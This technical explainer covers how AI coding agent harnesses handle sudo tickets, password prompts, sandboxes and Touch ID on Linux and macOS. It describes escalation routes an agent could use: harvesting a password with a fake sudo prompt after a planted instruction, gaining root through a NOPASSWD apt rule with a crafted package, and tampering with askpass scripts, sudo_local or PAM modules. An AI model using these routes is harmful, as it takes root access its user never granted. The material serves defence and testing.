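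A ticket from Dana's window shouldn't match such a command, so sudo prompts in the new terminal. *Cursor CLI shell interaction*, a user's feature request on Cursor's forum, describes using ctrl+f in Gemini CLI to enter a sudo password this way. The password reaches sudo through the harness, so Dana has to trust Gemini CLI with it, even though sudo normally keeps it off the screen.

Synaps CLI, a smaller terminal agent, detaches its commands and collects the password itself. In version 0.1.6, Synaps CLI's *bash.rs* handles a sudo command as follows:

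1. It starts a new shell for the command and calls `setsid`, so the shell has no controlling terminal.
2. It defines a shell function named `sudo` that adds the `-S` option, so sudo doesn't need a terminal for the password.
3. It watches the command's error output for the word "password".
4. It asks Dana for the password in its own interface and writes the answer to the command's input.
5. It replaces the password with "[redacted]" if it appears in output meant for the model.

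Dana's earlier ticket doesn't apply, because each command runs in a new session with no terminal. Two sudo calls in one command line can share an approval, since they have the same parent shell. The shell function doesn't affect scripts that call sudo or commands that give its full path, so those calls still look for a terminal and fail if they need a password. The default 30-second limit for a command includes the time Dana takes to type.

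A more serious weakness is that Synaps can't verify that sudo printed the prompt. Any command that writes `[sudo] password for dana:` to its error output will trigger the password box and receive the answer. The program's own tests use a fake prompt like this to check that the box works. The redaction matches only the exact password, so it would miss an encoded copy, and it doesn't stop a command from saving the password in a file. An attacker could therefore use a planted instruction to steal Dana's password without exploiting a flaw in sudo, and the password would remain useful long after a ticket had expired.

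In VS Code, GitHub Copilot has refused password prompts when it approves commands automatically. In *Terminal command cancelled passoword or other secret* (May 2026), dorkmo posted the message that appeared after an editor update. Copilot had cancelled a command because it prompted for a password, and the user was instructed to run the command interactively. This safeguard keeps Copilot from supplying a password, but if the agent's terminal has a valid ticket, sudo doesn't prompt and the safeguard isn't triggered.

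One unofficial reply advised running the command by hand once, after which Copilot would keep the authentication for the rest of the session. This is only partly right, because sudo keeps the authentication, and by default the agent can use the ticket only in the same terminal session and until it expires. dorkmo was also working with an Arduino X8, a small Linux computer. If the commands ran on that board through a remote login, an approval on the developer's own machine would have had no effect there.

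Other replies suggested putting the password in the command with `echo` and `sudo -S`. This would give the agent the password in plain text, which is a far greater exposure than a ticket.

### Claude Code and Antigravity CLI

It is unclear whether a command run by Claude Code can find Dana's ticket. Anthropic's description of the sandbox, which covers changes up to version 2.1.285, is about file and network access, neither of which determines which terminal sudo finds. The sandbox is off by default, so it doesn't stop sudo from starting unless someone turns it on.

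With Claude Code's sandbox on, sudo should fail on Linux as it does in Codex, because Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, which normally sets `no_new_privs`. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has turned on `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. The same sudo command could therefore fail on one machine and succeed on another with identical agent settings. On the Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which leaves the same uncertainty as with Codex.

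After a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In Manual mode, Dana sees a prompt labelled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In Auto mode, the reviewing model determines whether the retry runs, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the retry runs without a prompt. A rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. So if Dana has allowed `sudo apt` commands to avoid repeated prompts, Claude can retry them outside the sandbox with no check except sudo's own.

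Dana can also type commands at Claude Code's `!` prompt, and these usually run outside the sandbox. Running `sudo -v` there might leave a ticket that the agent could use, or the ticket might belong to a session that ends with the command.

How Antigravity CLI starts shell commands is equally uncertain. Google introduced it in May 2026 as the successor to Gemini CLI, which stopped serving most individual users on 18 June but remained available to organisations with the right licences. Google promised to keep several features, including subagents and hooks, but warned that the new program wouldn't match the old one in every respect at first. The announcement doesn't cover how commands are started, and Antigravity may not use pseudo-terminals even though Gemini CLI does.

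### One agent, two versions of sudo

Sudo's password prompt can fail because of the terminal setup, even when the user is present and ready to type. iiwaasnet describes such a case in *Interactive password prompt broken when sudo-rs is invoked from non-standard PTY setups*, a bug report about another coding agent, Kiro CLI 2.2.0, on Ubuntu 26.04. The agent ran `sudo -k && sudo whoami`, which forces a new authentication check.

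With sudo-rs 0.2.13, the password prompt hung, and raw control codes appeared in place of the typed characters. The same test worked on the same machine with the original sudo 1.9.17. The user got the same failure in more than one terminal program, so a fault in any one of them is an unlikely cause.

This is one user's report, and it compares two versions of sudo, not two terminal setups. Still, sudo-rs is Ubuntu's standard sudo and people type passwords into it every day, so the most likely explanation is a bad interaction with the terminal that Kiro provides. A valid ticket would have avoided the failure by skipping the prompt, so a user who wanted to keep working might well make approvals last longer.

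An Ubuntu bug report, *command permanently stop*, describes a related fault that can occur after authentication. When the output of a sudo-rs command is piped, the system may stop the command for trying to control the terminal from the background. Sudo-rs then puts the command in the foreground and resumes it. If the system stops the command again, sudo-rs suspends the whole group, including itself, so nothing is left to resume them. An agent that captures output through pipes could hit this fault even with a valid ticket.

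### A harmless test

Dana can find out how a particular agent behaves in about two minutes. The test runs only `true`, a command that does nothing. Before starting the agent, Dana opens the terminal window it will use and enters these lines one at a time:

    sudo -k
    sudo -n true; echo "exit $?"
    sudo -v
    ps -o sid,tty -p $$

The first line cancels any approval for this session, so the second should fail with a nonzero exit code. If it succeeds, the sudoers rules don't require authentication for `true`, and you can't use this test to learn about tickets. The third line prompts Dana to authenticate, and the fourth prints the session number and the terminal. On a Mac, `ps -o tty -p $$` prints only the terminal.

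Dana then starts the agent in the same window and has it run this line, with the same change to `ps` on a Mac:

    ps -o sid,tty -p $$; sudo -n true; echo "exit $?"

`ps` is more reliable here than `tty`, which checks only standard input. If a harness has closed standard input, `tty` reports no terminal even when the command is still in Dana's session.

| Terminal the agent reports | Result of `sudo -n true` | Likely meaning |
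|---|---|---|
| the same as Dana's | exit 0 | the agent can use approvals given in this window |
| none (`?`, or `??` on a Mac) | password required | the harness detaches its commands |
| a different one | password required | the harness creates a pseudo-terminal |
| a different one, or none | exit 0 | the ticket type is `global`, or Dana has already approved a command in the agent's shell |
| any | error about "no new privileges" | the command is in a Linux sandbox or a restricted container |

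If the harness offers to retry outside the sandbox, Dana can accept and compare the two results. The agent's own rules may also block sudo, and then Dana learns nothing about the ticket from the test.

A failure could mean that the ticket has expired, so Dana should leave the agent promptly and run `sudo -n true` in the window again. If it succeeds there, the ticket was valid and the agent couldn't use it. To see whether the agent's shell could keep an approval of its own, Dana can have the agent print its session number in two separate commands. On Linux, if the two numbers match, the shell could keep one. Afterward, `sudo -K` removes every ticket the test left behind.

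## Cursor on Linux: what happened when the agent's terminal lost sudo

Cursor is a code editor based on VS Code, with a built-in coding agent. In autumn 2025, Linux users reported on its support forum that the agent could no longer run sudo. Until then, they had typed the password into the agent's shell. The change stopped the agent from reusing those approvals, but it also stopped users from giving new ones. Some of the workarounds protect root less well than a sudo ticket does.

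Most of the evidence is bug reports, which show that the failure occurred in particular versions and what some users did about it. They can't show how common it was, because people without a problem rarely open a thread.

### How the shared terminal disappeared

In Cursor 1.3 (July 2025), the agent ran commands in the editor's native terminal. According to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*, users could bring that terminal to the front with one click and take over. They could therefore answer a sudo prompt themselves.

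One user in *Agent is unable to use sudo due to no TTY* recalled that Cursor would cache the password "for a while". The cache was almost certainly sudo's ticket. On the user's Ubuntu 24.04 system, one password could therefore cover a long series of commands if the agent's shell stayed open.

Users disagree about when this stopped working. The same user reported the fault in version 1.7.17, built on 29 September 2025, but thought it went back to at least 1.5. According to *Regression*, 1.5 was the last version that worked, and another user stayed on it for that reason. Cursor changed the agent's terminal in 1.5, whose release notes are headed *Linear integration, improved Agent terminal, and OS notifications*, and again in the next release, apparently 1.6, which may explain the disagreement.

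Cursor made the later change to stop commands from hanging or failing to exit. As with Codex, sudo probably broke as a side effect of fixing the terminal. Other commands that need user input had the same problem. *Agent Terminal* lists password-based SSH logins, scripts that use `read`, and `apt install` without `-y`, the option that confirms the installation in advance.

The user on 1.7.17 had spent a month or two copying each sudo command into a separate terminal and pasting the output back to the agent. In the same thread, two people wrote that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a third expected to. One of the two who cancelled had spent half an hour at a time getting the agent to use the terminal correctly, and had to start again after each restart. Users of Google's Antigravity editor made a similar complaint about version 1.23 in another thread titled *Regression*.

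### What the two error messages mean

In Cursor 1.7.39, built on 8 October 2025, sudo failed with the error "a terminal is required to read the password". The harness had evidently started the command without a terminal, so even a user at the machine could not enter the password.

In *Sudo not working*, a user of version 2.0.77, built on 13 November 2025, got "unable to read password: Input/output error" instead. Sudo had found something to read from, but the read failed. Linux typically returns this error when a background command tries to read from its terminal and the system can't pause it in the usual way, so the harness may have supplied a terminal but left the command in the background.

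Both messages come from the step where sudo collects the password, so sudo had not found a valid ticket in either case. They don't mean the password was wrong.

### Workarounds that stopped working

Cursor's staff usually recommended a setting called Legacy Terminal Tool, meant to bring back the old behaviour. On version 1.7.39, one user wrote that it completely fixed the problem, and another wrote that it solved nothing.

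*Can not provide sudo password to agent* records that it also failed for a user of version 2.0.34, built on 29 October. The user then found that a small arrow above the agent's command opened a full terminal connected to the agent. The user preferred this to the original arrangement, and staff began recommending it too.

On 10 December, vibe-qa (2025) reported that sudo was impossible to use in version 2.2.8. Dean Rie, replying for Cursor, said the agent didn't currently support commands that needed sudo or root.

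*Sudo not working (again!) in terminal (Cursor version 2.3.40)* describes a fault that kept returning after Cursor seemed to have fixed it. The legacy setting no longer helped in version 2.3.40, built on 16 January 2026. Another user wrote that sudo had worked in the version before 2.4.21 but now failed too quickly for them to click the arrow.

In *Agent won´t accept sudo pass anymore*, a user of Cursor 2.4.37 describes giving the agent the sudo password in the chat. The model refused to use it and called sharing it a leak. Staff attributed the refusal to the model's behaviour, not a Cursor bug. The refusal was reasonable, since a password written into a command can end up in the shell history, the process list and logs.

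But the model's refusal explains only part of that report. The user had also turned on the legacy setting and saw no password prompt in the terminal before the agent moved on. Staff then acknowledged that the agent sometimes skipped past the command too fast, a fault that would have remained even with a model willing to handle passwords.

### What check each workaround leaves

Cursor can ask for approval before it runs a command, depending on its settings. The table covers only the protection that remains after Cursor starts the command, assuming sudo uses its default ticket type.

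| Workaround | What Dana does | What the agent's next root command needs |
|---|---|---|
| copying commands by hand | runs each command in a separate terminal | Dana to run it |
| Legacy Terminal Tool | types the password in the agent's shell | nothing more while the shell stays open and the ticket is valid |
| arrow above the command | types the password in that command's terminal | a new password, unless it runs in the same terminal session |
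| askpass window | types the password in a separate window | usually a new password, unless the parent process and session are the same |
| root shell left open in `screen` | logs in as root once | no further authentication |
| NOPASSWD rule for apt | adds the rule once | no authentication for apt |

Copying commands by hand gives Dana the best chance to read each one. The arrow is nearly as good when it works, because Dana enters the password next to the command that needs it.

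The askpass script in *Agent Terminal* opens a password window with Zenity or KDialog, which display dialogs on Linux desktops. The agent has to run `sudo -A`, and the password then goes to sudo without passing through the model. But the window's title is only "Sudo Password", so Dana can't tell from it which command is waiting. One example, `sudo -A apt install -y php8.3`, skips apt's usual confirmation, so the password window may be Dana's last chance to stop the installation.

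The script is also an ordinary file in Dana's home directory, so an agent following a planted instruction could edit it to save a copy of the password before passing it on. If neither dialog program is present, the script tries to read the password from the terminal, which fails for the same reason as before.

vibe-qa's solution was a root login left open in `screen`, a program that, like tmux, keeps shells running. If Dana starts `screen` from an ordinary account and then becomes root inside it, any program in Dana's account can type into that root shell. The shell no longer needs a ticket, so neither the timeout nor `sudo -K` closes it.

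Rie suggested running commands by hand in the root session, with Cursor set to ask every time, or continuing to use `screen`. vibe-qa objected that running commands one by one defeated the purpose of an agent and cost more, because each result counted as a new reply.

### Why a NOPASSWD rule for apt comes close to full root access

For the user of 2.4.37, staff recommended removing the password check for Ubuntu's package manager. With Dana's name, the rule reads:

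    dana ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/apt, /usr/bin/apt-get

Staff said this was the only consistently reliable workaround and advised keeping the list of programs as short as possible. The list is short, but it includes apt, which can do almost anything on the machine.

A Debian or Ubuntu package can contain scripts as well as files. The package manager runs these scripts as root during installation, since they may need to create system accounts or start services. An agent could use this to get full root access:

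1. It writes a script and puts it in a package in Dana's home directory. This requires no special permission.
2. It runs `sudo apt install` on that package. The rule sets no limits on apt's arguments, so sudo accepts a local file as readily as a package from Ubuntu.
3. The package manager runs the script as root. The script could, for example, add a rule that lets Dana's account run every command without a password.

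Instead of building the package, the agent could download one by following a planted instruction disguised as an ordinary step in setting up a project.

Staff suggested naming the file `cursor-nopasswd`, but the rule applies to Dana's account, not to Cursor. Any program running under that account can use it, from any terminal, until somebody removes it. By contrast, a ticket in the old shared shell worked by default only in that terminal session, and on Ubuntu 24.04 it expired after 15 minutes without a sudo command.

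Dana could narrow the rule by including the full command:

    dana ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/apt-get install -y php8.3

Sudo would then accept only those arguments, and the scripts would come from a package in the machine's configured software sources. This is considerably safer, but an agent could still get around the restriction. Eric, in *Feature Request*, wanted the agent to answer package prompts with the choices Y, I, N, O, D and Z. Debian's package manager offers these when a new configuration file conflicts with one the user has changed. Z opens a shell, which runs as root during a sudo installation, so an agent that can press Z can run any command.

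Removing the usable terminal had one security benefit, which was that an agent could no longer keep running sudo for hours after someone typed a password into its shell. But users still needed to install packages and configure services. Without a reliable place to enter a password, one user kept a root shell open, another pasted the password into a chat, and staff recommended a permanent exception for apt. For those users, losing the terminal probably made root access less safe.

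### When sudo failed in the user's own terminal

Cursor 3 came out on 2 April 2026 (Henry, 2026). Later that month, a user running version 3.1.15 on Ubuntu 22.04 reported a different failure (*Linux*). Sudo didn't work in a terminal the user had opened inside Cursor, even without the agent, but the same command worked in a terminal outside the editor.

The error was about the "no new privileges" flag, which also blocks sudo in Codex's Linux sandbox. Colin, replying for Cursor, suspected a known VS Code problem in which the editor restarts with the flag set after an update, and every terminal it opens inherits the flag. He suggested quitting the editor completely and starting it again from a shell.

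The user had only reloaded the window, which probably left the affected process running. Sudo worked after a reboot. This fits Colin's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reboot clears many other faults.

Workarounds that started sudo inside the editor wouldn't have helped, because the flag would have blocked it. A user who tried the apt rule would have seen no effect and might have left it in place, in which case it would have started working after the next clean restart.

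### The terminal tool and the current state

Cursor's separate terminal tool got a better solution in January 2026, at about the time of the 2.3 and 2.4 reports. Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026) describes a masked password prompt that passes the password to sudo through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The password never reaches the model. The feature request in *Cursor CLI shell interaction* ends with a reply saying the problem seemed fixed.

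Cursor's *CLI Improvements and Mermaid ASCII Diagrams*, from February, mentions a "hardened" askpass helper, which still involves a person but doesn't need the old interactive shell. *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, also from Cursor, announced the inline prompt for the terminal tool but listed no equivalent for the editor.

The prompt needed several fixes. In April, Cursor added desktop notifications that appeared when sudo was waiting for the user. In July, it fixed a bug that left queued requests stuck on "Authenticating…", so that each one opened a new prompt. The November 2026 copy of Cursor's changelog also lists a fix that makes the tool send exactly what the user typed instead of an outdated value.

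Docker's agent uses a similar socket. According to its documentation, every child process of a sudo command can read the socket's address and access token, so a program the model starts may be able to get the password even if the model can't.

The editor's current behavior is less certain. Eric's request, apparently from the 3.x period, still describes an agent that stops or waits indefinitely at a sudo prompt, unlike GitHub Copilot, which could handle such prompts. Among 30 Linux topics on Cursor's forum last active between 12 October and 12 November 2026, no title mentions sudo and four concern the sandbox. Cursor may have fixed the prompt, or users may have settled on workarounds and stopped reporting it.

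*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Cursor had become Grok Build, after SpaceX bought the company in August. The editor keeps Cursor's harness, so the new name alone shouldn't change how sudo behaves in the editor. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) adds that SpaceX's own terminal tool now uses the same harness but keeps its existing interface. Users of that tool may therefore not get the password prompt that Cursor built for its own interface.

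## Touch ID for sudo on the Mac

On a Mac with Touch ID, sudo can accept a fingerprint instead of a password. macOS shows the request in a dialog outside the terminal, so an agent whose commands have no terminal can probably still trigger it. If Dana touches the sensor, the command runs and sudo creates the same kind of ticket as it would after a password.

### The line that turns it on

A Mac's sudo requires a password until an administrator changes its PAM list. Apple includes a PAM module for Touch ID, `pam_tid.so`, and one line turns it on:

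    auth  sufficient  pam_tid.so

johnk, in *Touch ID sudo*, puts the line above `pam_opendirectory.so`, the module that normally requests the password. As in the Linux list shown earlier, "sufficient" makes the fingerprint an alternative to the password. If the line were "required", Dana would lose sudo whenever the reader was out of reach, for example in a remote login, or with the laptop closed and an external keyboard that has no reader.

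### From a file that updates erased to one that lasts

Touch ID came to the Mac in 2016. According to 0xmachos, developers almost immediately wrote their own PAM modules for sudo, and Apple's module probably first shipped with macOS High Sierra in September 2017. Apple's module was easy to miss, and Arko (2020), in *sudo with TouchID and Apple Watch, even inside tmux*, credits a tip on Twitter that year with making it known.

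For the next six years, users added the line to `/etc/pam.d/sudo`. Every macOS update, however small, replaced that file with Apple's original, and sudo went back to requiring a password. Moren (2023) admits in *Quick Tip* to giving up on the feature for this reason.

Apple fixed this in macOS Sonoma in 2023. Apple's *What's new for enterprise in macOS Sonoma* lists a separate file, `/etc/pam.d/sudo_local`, whose contents persist across updates. The main file includes it, so an update can replace the main file and leave the user's line alone. Apple also supplies a template that already contains the line, with a `#` in front to disable it. Dana uses sudo to copy the template, `sudo_local.template`, to a file named `sudo_local` in the same folder, and then opens the copy as root in a text editor.

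Deleting the `#` turns Touch ID on. The method still worked on macOS 15.4, where 9to5Mac demonstrated it, and on macOS 26.5 in May 2026. In *Touch ID for sudo permanently disabled on one user account*, dominik_niebuhr (2026) describes a Mac running macOS 26.5 on which a new account got the Touch ID prompt at the first attempt, but an older account didn't.

macOS updates preserve harmful changes to `sudo_local` as well as useful ones. An agent that gets to run one command as root could add `pam_permit.so`, a module that always reports success, to the file. Sudo would then run any command the sudoers rules allow without authenticating the user.

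### From the sudo call to the ticket

Suppose Dana has turned on Touch ID and has no valid ticket. A sudo command then goes through these steps:

1. Sudo finds a rule that allows the command but requires authentication, and calls PAM.
2. PAM calls `pam_tid`, which requests authentication from macOS.
3. macOS displays its dialog, and Dana touches the reader.
4. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor built into the Mac's chip, compares the fingerprint with the ones it holds. As 9to5Mac explains, it returns only a yes or a no, so sudo never receives the fingerprint.
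5. After a yes, `pam_tid` reports success. PAM skips the password module and reports success to sudo.
6. Sudo writes the ticket and runs the command.

If there is a valid ticket, sudo skips steps 2 to 5, and no dialog appears.

In step 2, the module very likely uses a macOS permission named `com.apple.security.sudo`. According to DSSW's *com.apple.security.sudo*, the rule for this permission in macOS 10.13 and 10.14 requires the requesting program to have an entitlement (a special permission in its code signature) and the owner of the login session to authenticate. The entitlement requirement should stop an agent's own program from making this request directly, but that gives little protection when the agent can call sudo instead.

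### When the touch fails or Dana cancels

If the reader doesn't recognise the finger, the dialog shakes and Dana can try again. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is that authentication request genuine or fake?* (2024) explains that if Touch ID still fails, or if Dana clicks "Use Password…", the dialog expands to show a password field. Entering the correct password completes the check just as a touch would, so success from `pam_tid` doesn't prove that anybody touched the reader.

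The Cancel button is easier to misunderstand because it ends the Touch ID request but not the sudo command. PAM treats the cancellation as a failed "sufficient" module and moves on to the password. In an ordinary terminal window, Dana then gets the usual password prompt, as *Configure Touch ID for sudo access in Terminal.app* notes.

When an agent runs sudo, the effect of clicking Cancel depends on how the harness started the command. Without a terminal or an askpass helper, sudo can't read a password and stops with an error, so Cancel works as a refusal. In a pseudo-terminal, sudo waits at a password prompt. But if the agent is supplying Dana's password through `sudo -S`, sudo reads it after Dana clicks Cancel and runs the command as root anyway.

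### What the dialog shows

The dialog doesn't show the command. In Apple's *authorization.prompts.strings*, a file of prompt texts from an older macOS release, the message for sudo consists of a blank for an application's name and the fixed text "is trying to execute a command as administrator". Apple's *authorization.dfr.prompts.strings* has a shorter text that doesn't name an application, apparently for the Touch Bar, the narrow touchscreen above the keyboard on some MacBook Pros.

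Apple may have changed the wording since, but the general layout seems the same. The Eclectic Light Company's later guide, *How to recognise a genuine password request* (2025), covers the current design. Both guides list an icon, the application's name, the general purpose of the request, an instruction and two buttons. Neither lists a command, a terminal or the process that called sudo.

The application's name in the dialog is unlikely to help Dana recognize an agent's request. If macOS fills in "sudo", the program making the request, the dialog is identical for every caller. If it fills in the name of the terminal program, Dana could tell a request in Cursor from one in Apple's Terminal, but not an agent's request from Dana's own in the same program.

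Suppose Dana types a sudo command in one window just as a detached agent calls sudo elsewhere. The agent's dialog may appear first, and Dana, expecting one, touches the fingerprint reader and approves the agent's command. If the agent shares Dana's terminal session, one dialog may authorize both commands because sudo locks the ticket.

The Eclectic Light Company points out that the dialog's response to a finger is hard to forge. This helps Dana recognise a fake window designed to collect a password. An agent's sudo call brings up the genuine dialog, so the response doesn't help there.

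Users of 1Password, a password manager with its own Touch ID prompt, have complained about the same lack of detail. In a 2026 forum thread by bep, *Add some more context to the Touch ID modal*, one user wrote that requests from agents and from compromised software packages would look exactly the same. The user wanted the prompt to show the full command and the process behind it. Apple's administrator prompts may once have given slightly more detail. Tsai (2025) quotes Adam Demasi's recollection that they showed the process name and the intended outcome until around Mac OS X Lion, released in 2011. But Demasi's example of an outcome is "run command as root", which wouldn't tell Dana which command.

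If the harness shows each command before running it, Dana can approve a sudo command and then expect one Touch ID dialog. If a dialog appears when Dana has neither typed nor approved a sudo command, Dana has good reason to click Cancel and look at what the agent is doing.

### Why an agent may not need a terminal

Cursor's agent on Linux failed because sudo had no way to receive the password. With Touch ID, the fingerprint sensor sends its input to macOS, so sudo doesn't need a terminal or an askpass helper to receive it.

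Miller's PAM code for sudo supports this. Sudo tries to read a password only when a PAM module requests text. If `pam_tid` succeeds first, the password module never runs, so sudo never tries to read from the missing terminal. A detached agent should therefore be able to call sudo, bring up the dialog and, if Dana touches the reader, run its command as root. This is an inference from the code, not a test with a coding agent, but it is consistent with Mac users seeing the dialog when other applications call sudo.

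Detaching a command with `setsid` shouldn't prevent this. `setsid` takes the command out of the Unix session that sudo records in the ticket, so a detached agent loses access to Dana's ticket. But the agent stays in the macOS login session, which Touch ID depends on. That session begins when Dana logs in at the screen and normally includes every program Dana starts there.

So the same harness design can produce different results on the two systems. On Linux with password authentication, a detached sudo command usually fails. On a Mac with Touch ID, it probably interrupts Dana with a request, perhaps while Dana is reading email in another program.

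Dana might also miss the Touch ID dialog. In *Does pam_tid.so plugin still work on current macOS?*, dacbarbos (2022) thought Touch ID had stopped working on macOS 12.2 because the dark dialog had opened without keyboard focus over a black full-screen terminal. Another user couldn't reproduce the loss of focus, so it may not be common, but an agent's command could wait behind such a dialog until the harness times out.

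### How `sudo -n` behaves

By default, `sudo -n` doesn't bring up the Touch ID dialog, because sudo stops before it calls `pam_tid`.

The `noninteractive_auth` option changes this. Miller (2022) explains in *sudo changeset 13708:bc9653ffe82f* that `-n` should reject a command only if sudo needs input from the user, and a PAM module may not need any. With the option on, `sudo -n` should therefore bring up the Touch ID dialog. The command runs if the user touches the sensor. If they cancel, the password module requests text, and sudo refuses because of `-n`. An administrator who turns the option on for some automatic form of authentication could cause scripts to interrupt Mac users with Touch ID requests.

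This also limits the test with `sudo -n true` described earlier. It shows whether the agent can use a ticket, but not whether it can bring up the dialog. To find that out, Dana can have the agent run this:

    sudo -k true

Here `-k` keeps an existing ticket from affecting the result. If the dialog appears, the agent can request a touch. If sudo reports that it needs a terminal and no dialog appears, Touch ID isn't available to the agent's commands.

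### Six root commands with one touch or six

Suppose an agent runs six root commands over eight minutes to set up a local web address for testing on Dana's Mac. The ticket settings are the defaults, and no ticket is valid at the start.

In the shared case, the agent's commands run in the terminal session where Dana started the agent. In the detached case, the harness runs each command in a new shell and a new session with no terminal.

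| Time | Agent's command | Shared terminal | Detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `sudo mkdir -p /etc/resolver` | touch | touch |
| 10:01 | `sudo cp test.conf /etc/resolver/test` | no check | touch |
| 10:03 | `sudo cp proxy.plist /Library/LaunchDaemons/` | no check | touch |
| 10:05 | `sudo chown root:wheel /Library/LaunchDaemons/proxy.plist` | no check | touch |
| 10:07 | `sudo launchctl bootstrap system /Library/LaunchDaemons/proxy.plist` | no check | touch |
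| 10:08 | `sudo killall -HUP mDNSResponder` | no check | touch |
| | **Total** | **1 touch** | **6 touches** |

In the shared terminal, each sudo command renews the ticket before it is five minutes old. After the last command, the agent has until 10:13 to run another. If Dana had used sudo in that terminal at 9:57, the command at 10:00 would also have run without a dialog, and none of the agent's commands would have required Dana's fingerprint.

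The detached agent needs six touches because each command has a new parent process and session. Dana at least has to be at the Mac for every command or every shell. If the agent puts all six commands in one script, one touch covers them all. The dialog looks the same in either case, so Dana can't tell whether the touch will cover one command or six.

The commands also differ in importance. The one at 10:07 starts a program that will run as root from then on, and in the shared terminal it needs no touch. In the detached case it does need a touch, but Dana sees the same dialog as she would for creating an empty folder. By the fifth request in seven minutes, many people would probably touch the fingerprint reader without thinking.

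Setting the timeout to zero would make the total six in both cases.

### What a touch keeps out of the transcript

Touch ID improves on a password mainly because Dana has no secret to type. The guide to *cc-sudo*, a tool for approving agents' root commands with Touch ID, warns that a password typed into an agent-driven terminal stays in the session's transcript. People nearby can also watch Dana type the password, and a program can imitate the password prompt, as with Synaps CLI. A touch leaves no text for an agent to store or send to an attacker, and the agent can't replay it later.

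Dana's password still works, however. An agent that has it can run sudo where Touch ID isn't available, such as in a new tmux session, and no dialog will appear. Touch ID does make a leak less likely, because Dana types the password less often.

The ticket is the same as after a password. Some helpers written for agents tie a touch to one particular command, but `pam_tid` doesn't.

### Where the dialog doesn't appear

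Touch ID doesn't work for sudo in a remote login, because SSH doesn't carry fingerprints from the reader on Dana's own machine. Sudo falls back to the password. An agent working on a remote Mac over SSH therefore has the same trouble with passwords as one on Linux.

tmux causes the same problem on a local Mac. It runs in the background so that its shells survive when the user logs out, which places them outside the macOS login session. Arko, who worked almost entirely in tmux and SSH, found no fix for three years. The eventual solution for tmux was `pam_reattach`, a separate PAM module that runs before `pam_tid` and moves sudo back into the active login session. MacPorts' *pam-reattach* offers it as a package for use with tmux and `screen`.

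The module restores a convenience for Dana, but it also lets an agent in a tmux window bring up the Touch ID dialog, even if that window isn't visible on the screen. PAM modules for sudo run as root, so if Dana's own account can write to the module's file, an agent could replace it and gain root the next time anybody calls sudo, before anyone touches the sensor.

iTerm2, a popular terminal program, can have the same fault. In *Touch ID no longer works with iTerm2 3.2.8 for sudo*, a user of macOS 10.14.3 got only password prompts there, while Apple's Terminal still worked. The usual remedy is to set "Allow sessions to survive logging out and back in" to "No" in iTerm2's advanced settings. The name of the setting suggests the same cause as with tmux.

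Screen recording can also suppress the dialog. *Touch ID not working when screen recording is active*, a support page from the time-tracking software company Time Doctor, describes this problem with `sudo -v` and lists Slack and Loom as other programs that may cause it. Some people with USB displays have had similar trouble. An agent that records the screen to operate graphical programs might also suppress the dialog, and Dana would then have to type a password while the agent was recording.

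A locked screen probably also blocks the dialog. *Touch ID doesn't work on the lock screen from a launch agent* describes a background program that requested Touch ID on a locked Mac running macOS Big Sur and got the error "Can't show UI while not in a console session". The program wasn't sudo, but if sudo behaves the same way, a detached agent can't get Touch ID approval after Dana locks the Mac and leaves. An agent in a shared terminal with a valid ticket can still use sudo, because sudo doesn't call `pam_tid` while the ticket is valid.

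In other cases the dialog appears but offers only a password field. This happened on dominik_niebuhr's older account, with the same error code as on the locked Mac, although the Mac was unlocked and Touch ID worked for other purposes. dominik_niebuhr suspected that a password recovery in March 2025 was the cause. The new account worked, which points to something in the old account, but not to the recovery in particular.

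A user of macOS 14.0 reported a similar change in *pam_tid.so asks for password instead of requesting for fingerprint* (2023). The top reply blamed an update for erasing the edit to `/etc/pam.d/sudo`. That doesn't fit the description, because without that edit sudo would have prompted in the terminal, but the user got a macOS window.

### Approval from an Apple Watch

Since macOS Catalina (2019), users can also approve a Touch ID request with an Apple Watch. According to Arko, the watch must be set up to unlock the Mac, and the wearer presses its button twice. On a Mac with a fingerprint reader, Moren had to click "Enter Password" before the dialog would accept either the password or the watch. iDownloadBlog's *How to enable Touch ID for Terminal on a Mac* describes the same steps for Sonoma. For Macs without a reader, Arko points to `pam-watchid`, a separate module that lets sudo use the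 watch.

A press on the watch is good evidence that its wearer responded. Compared with a touch on the Touch ID sensor, it is weaker evidence that they were looking at the Mac, because someone who has turned away from the desk can approve a request without seeing the terminal. Approving by watch doesn't change the totals in the six-command example.

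## Fingerprint readers on Linux

On Linux, sudo can also accept a fingerprint instead of a password, but the request appears as text in the terminal. If an agent's command has no terminal, the fingerprint reader may be waiting for a finger while no prompt appears on the screen. Some distributions enable fingerprint authentication for sudo during installation, and others leave that to the user.

### The drivers, the service and the PAM module

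The libfprint library contains the drivers for fingerprint readers, so it determines which laptops are supported. Fedora is still adding to it. *libfprint-1.94.10-5.fc44* (smallorange, 2026) lists new readers on Lenovo and Framework laptops.

Programs reach the library through fprintd, a background service. According to Debian's *libpam-fprintd*, fprintd solves problems that occur when several applications try to use the same reader at once. The PAM module, `pam_fprintd`, calls the service to check a finger and returns the result to PAM.

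The module's two main options are `max-tries`, which defaults to three, and `timeout`, which defaults to 30 seconds, according to freedesktop's *pam_fprintd* (2026). Setting either to a negative value removes its limit. Version 1.94.5 added unlimited waiting, according to fprintd's *NEWS*, which also lists a new minimum timeout of one second.

*pam_fprint* (Drake and Nocera, 2008), an older version of the module's source, restarts the timer for each try, so someone who kept offering the wrong finger could occupy the reader for almost 90 seconds. If nobody touches the reader, the module gives up after 30 seconds.

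### Whether sudo is covered by default

On Debian and Ubuntu, it isn't. The Debian Wiki says that a user who has installed the packages and enrolled a finger can log in with it at the desktop's login screen. Sudo accepts the finger only after an administrator runs this command, or ticks the same choice in the tool's menu:

    pam-auth-update --enable fprintd

The tool edits a PAM list that sudo shares with other programs. A user's list on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, contains these lines:

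    auth  [success=2 default=ignore]  pam_fprintd.so max_tries=1 timeout=10
    auth  [success=1 default=ignore]  pam_unix.so nullok_secure try_first_pass

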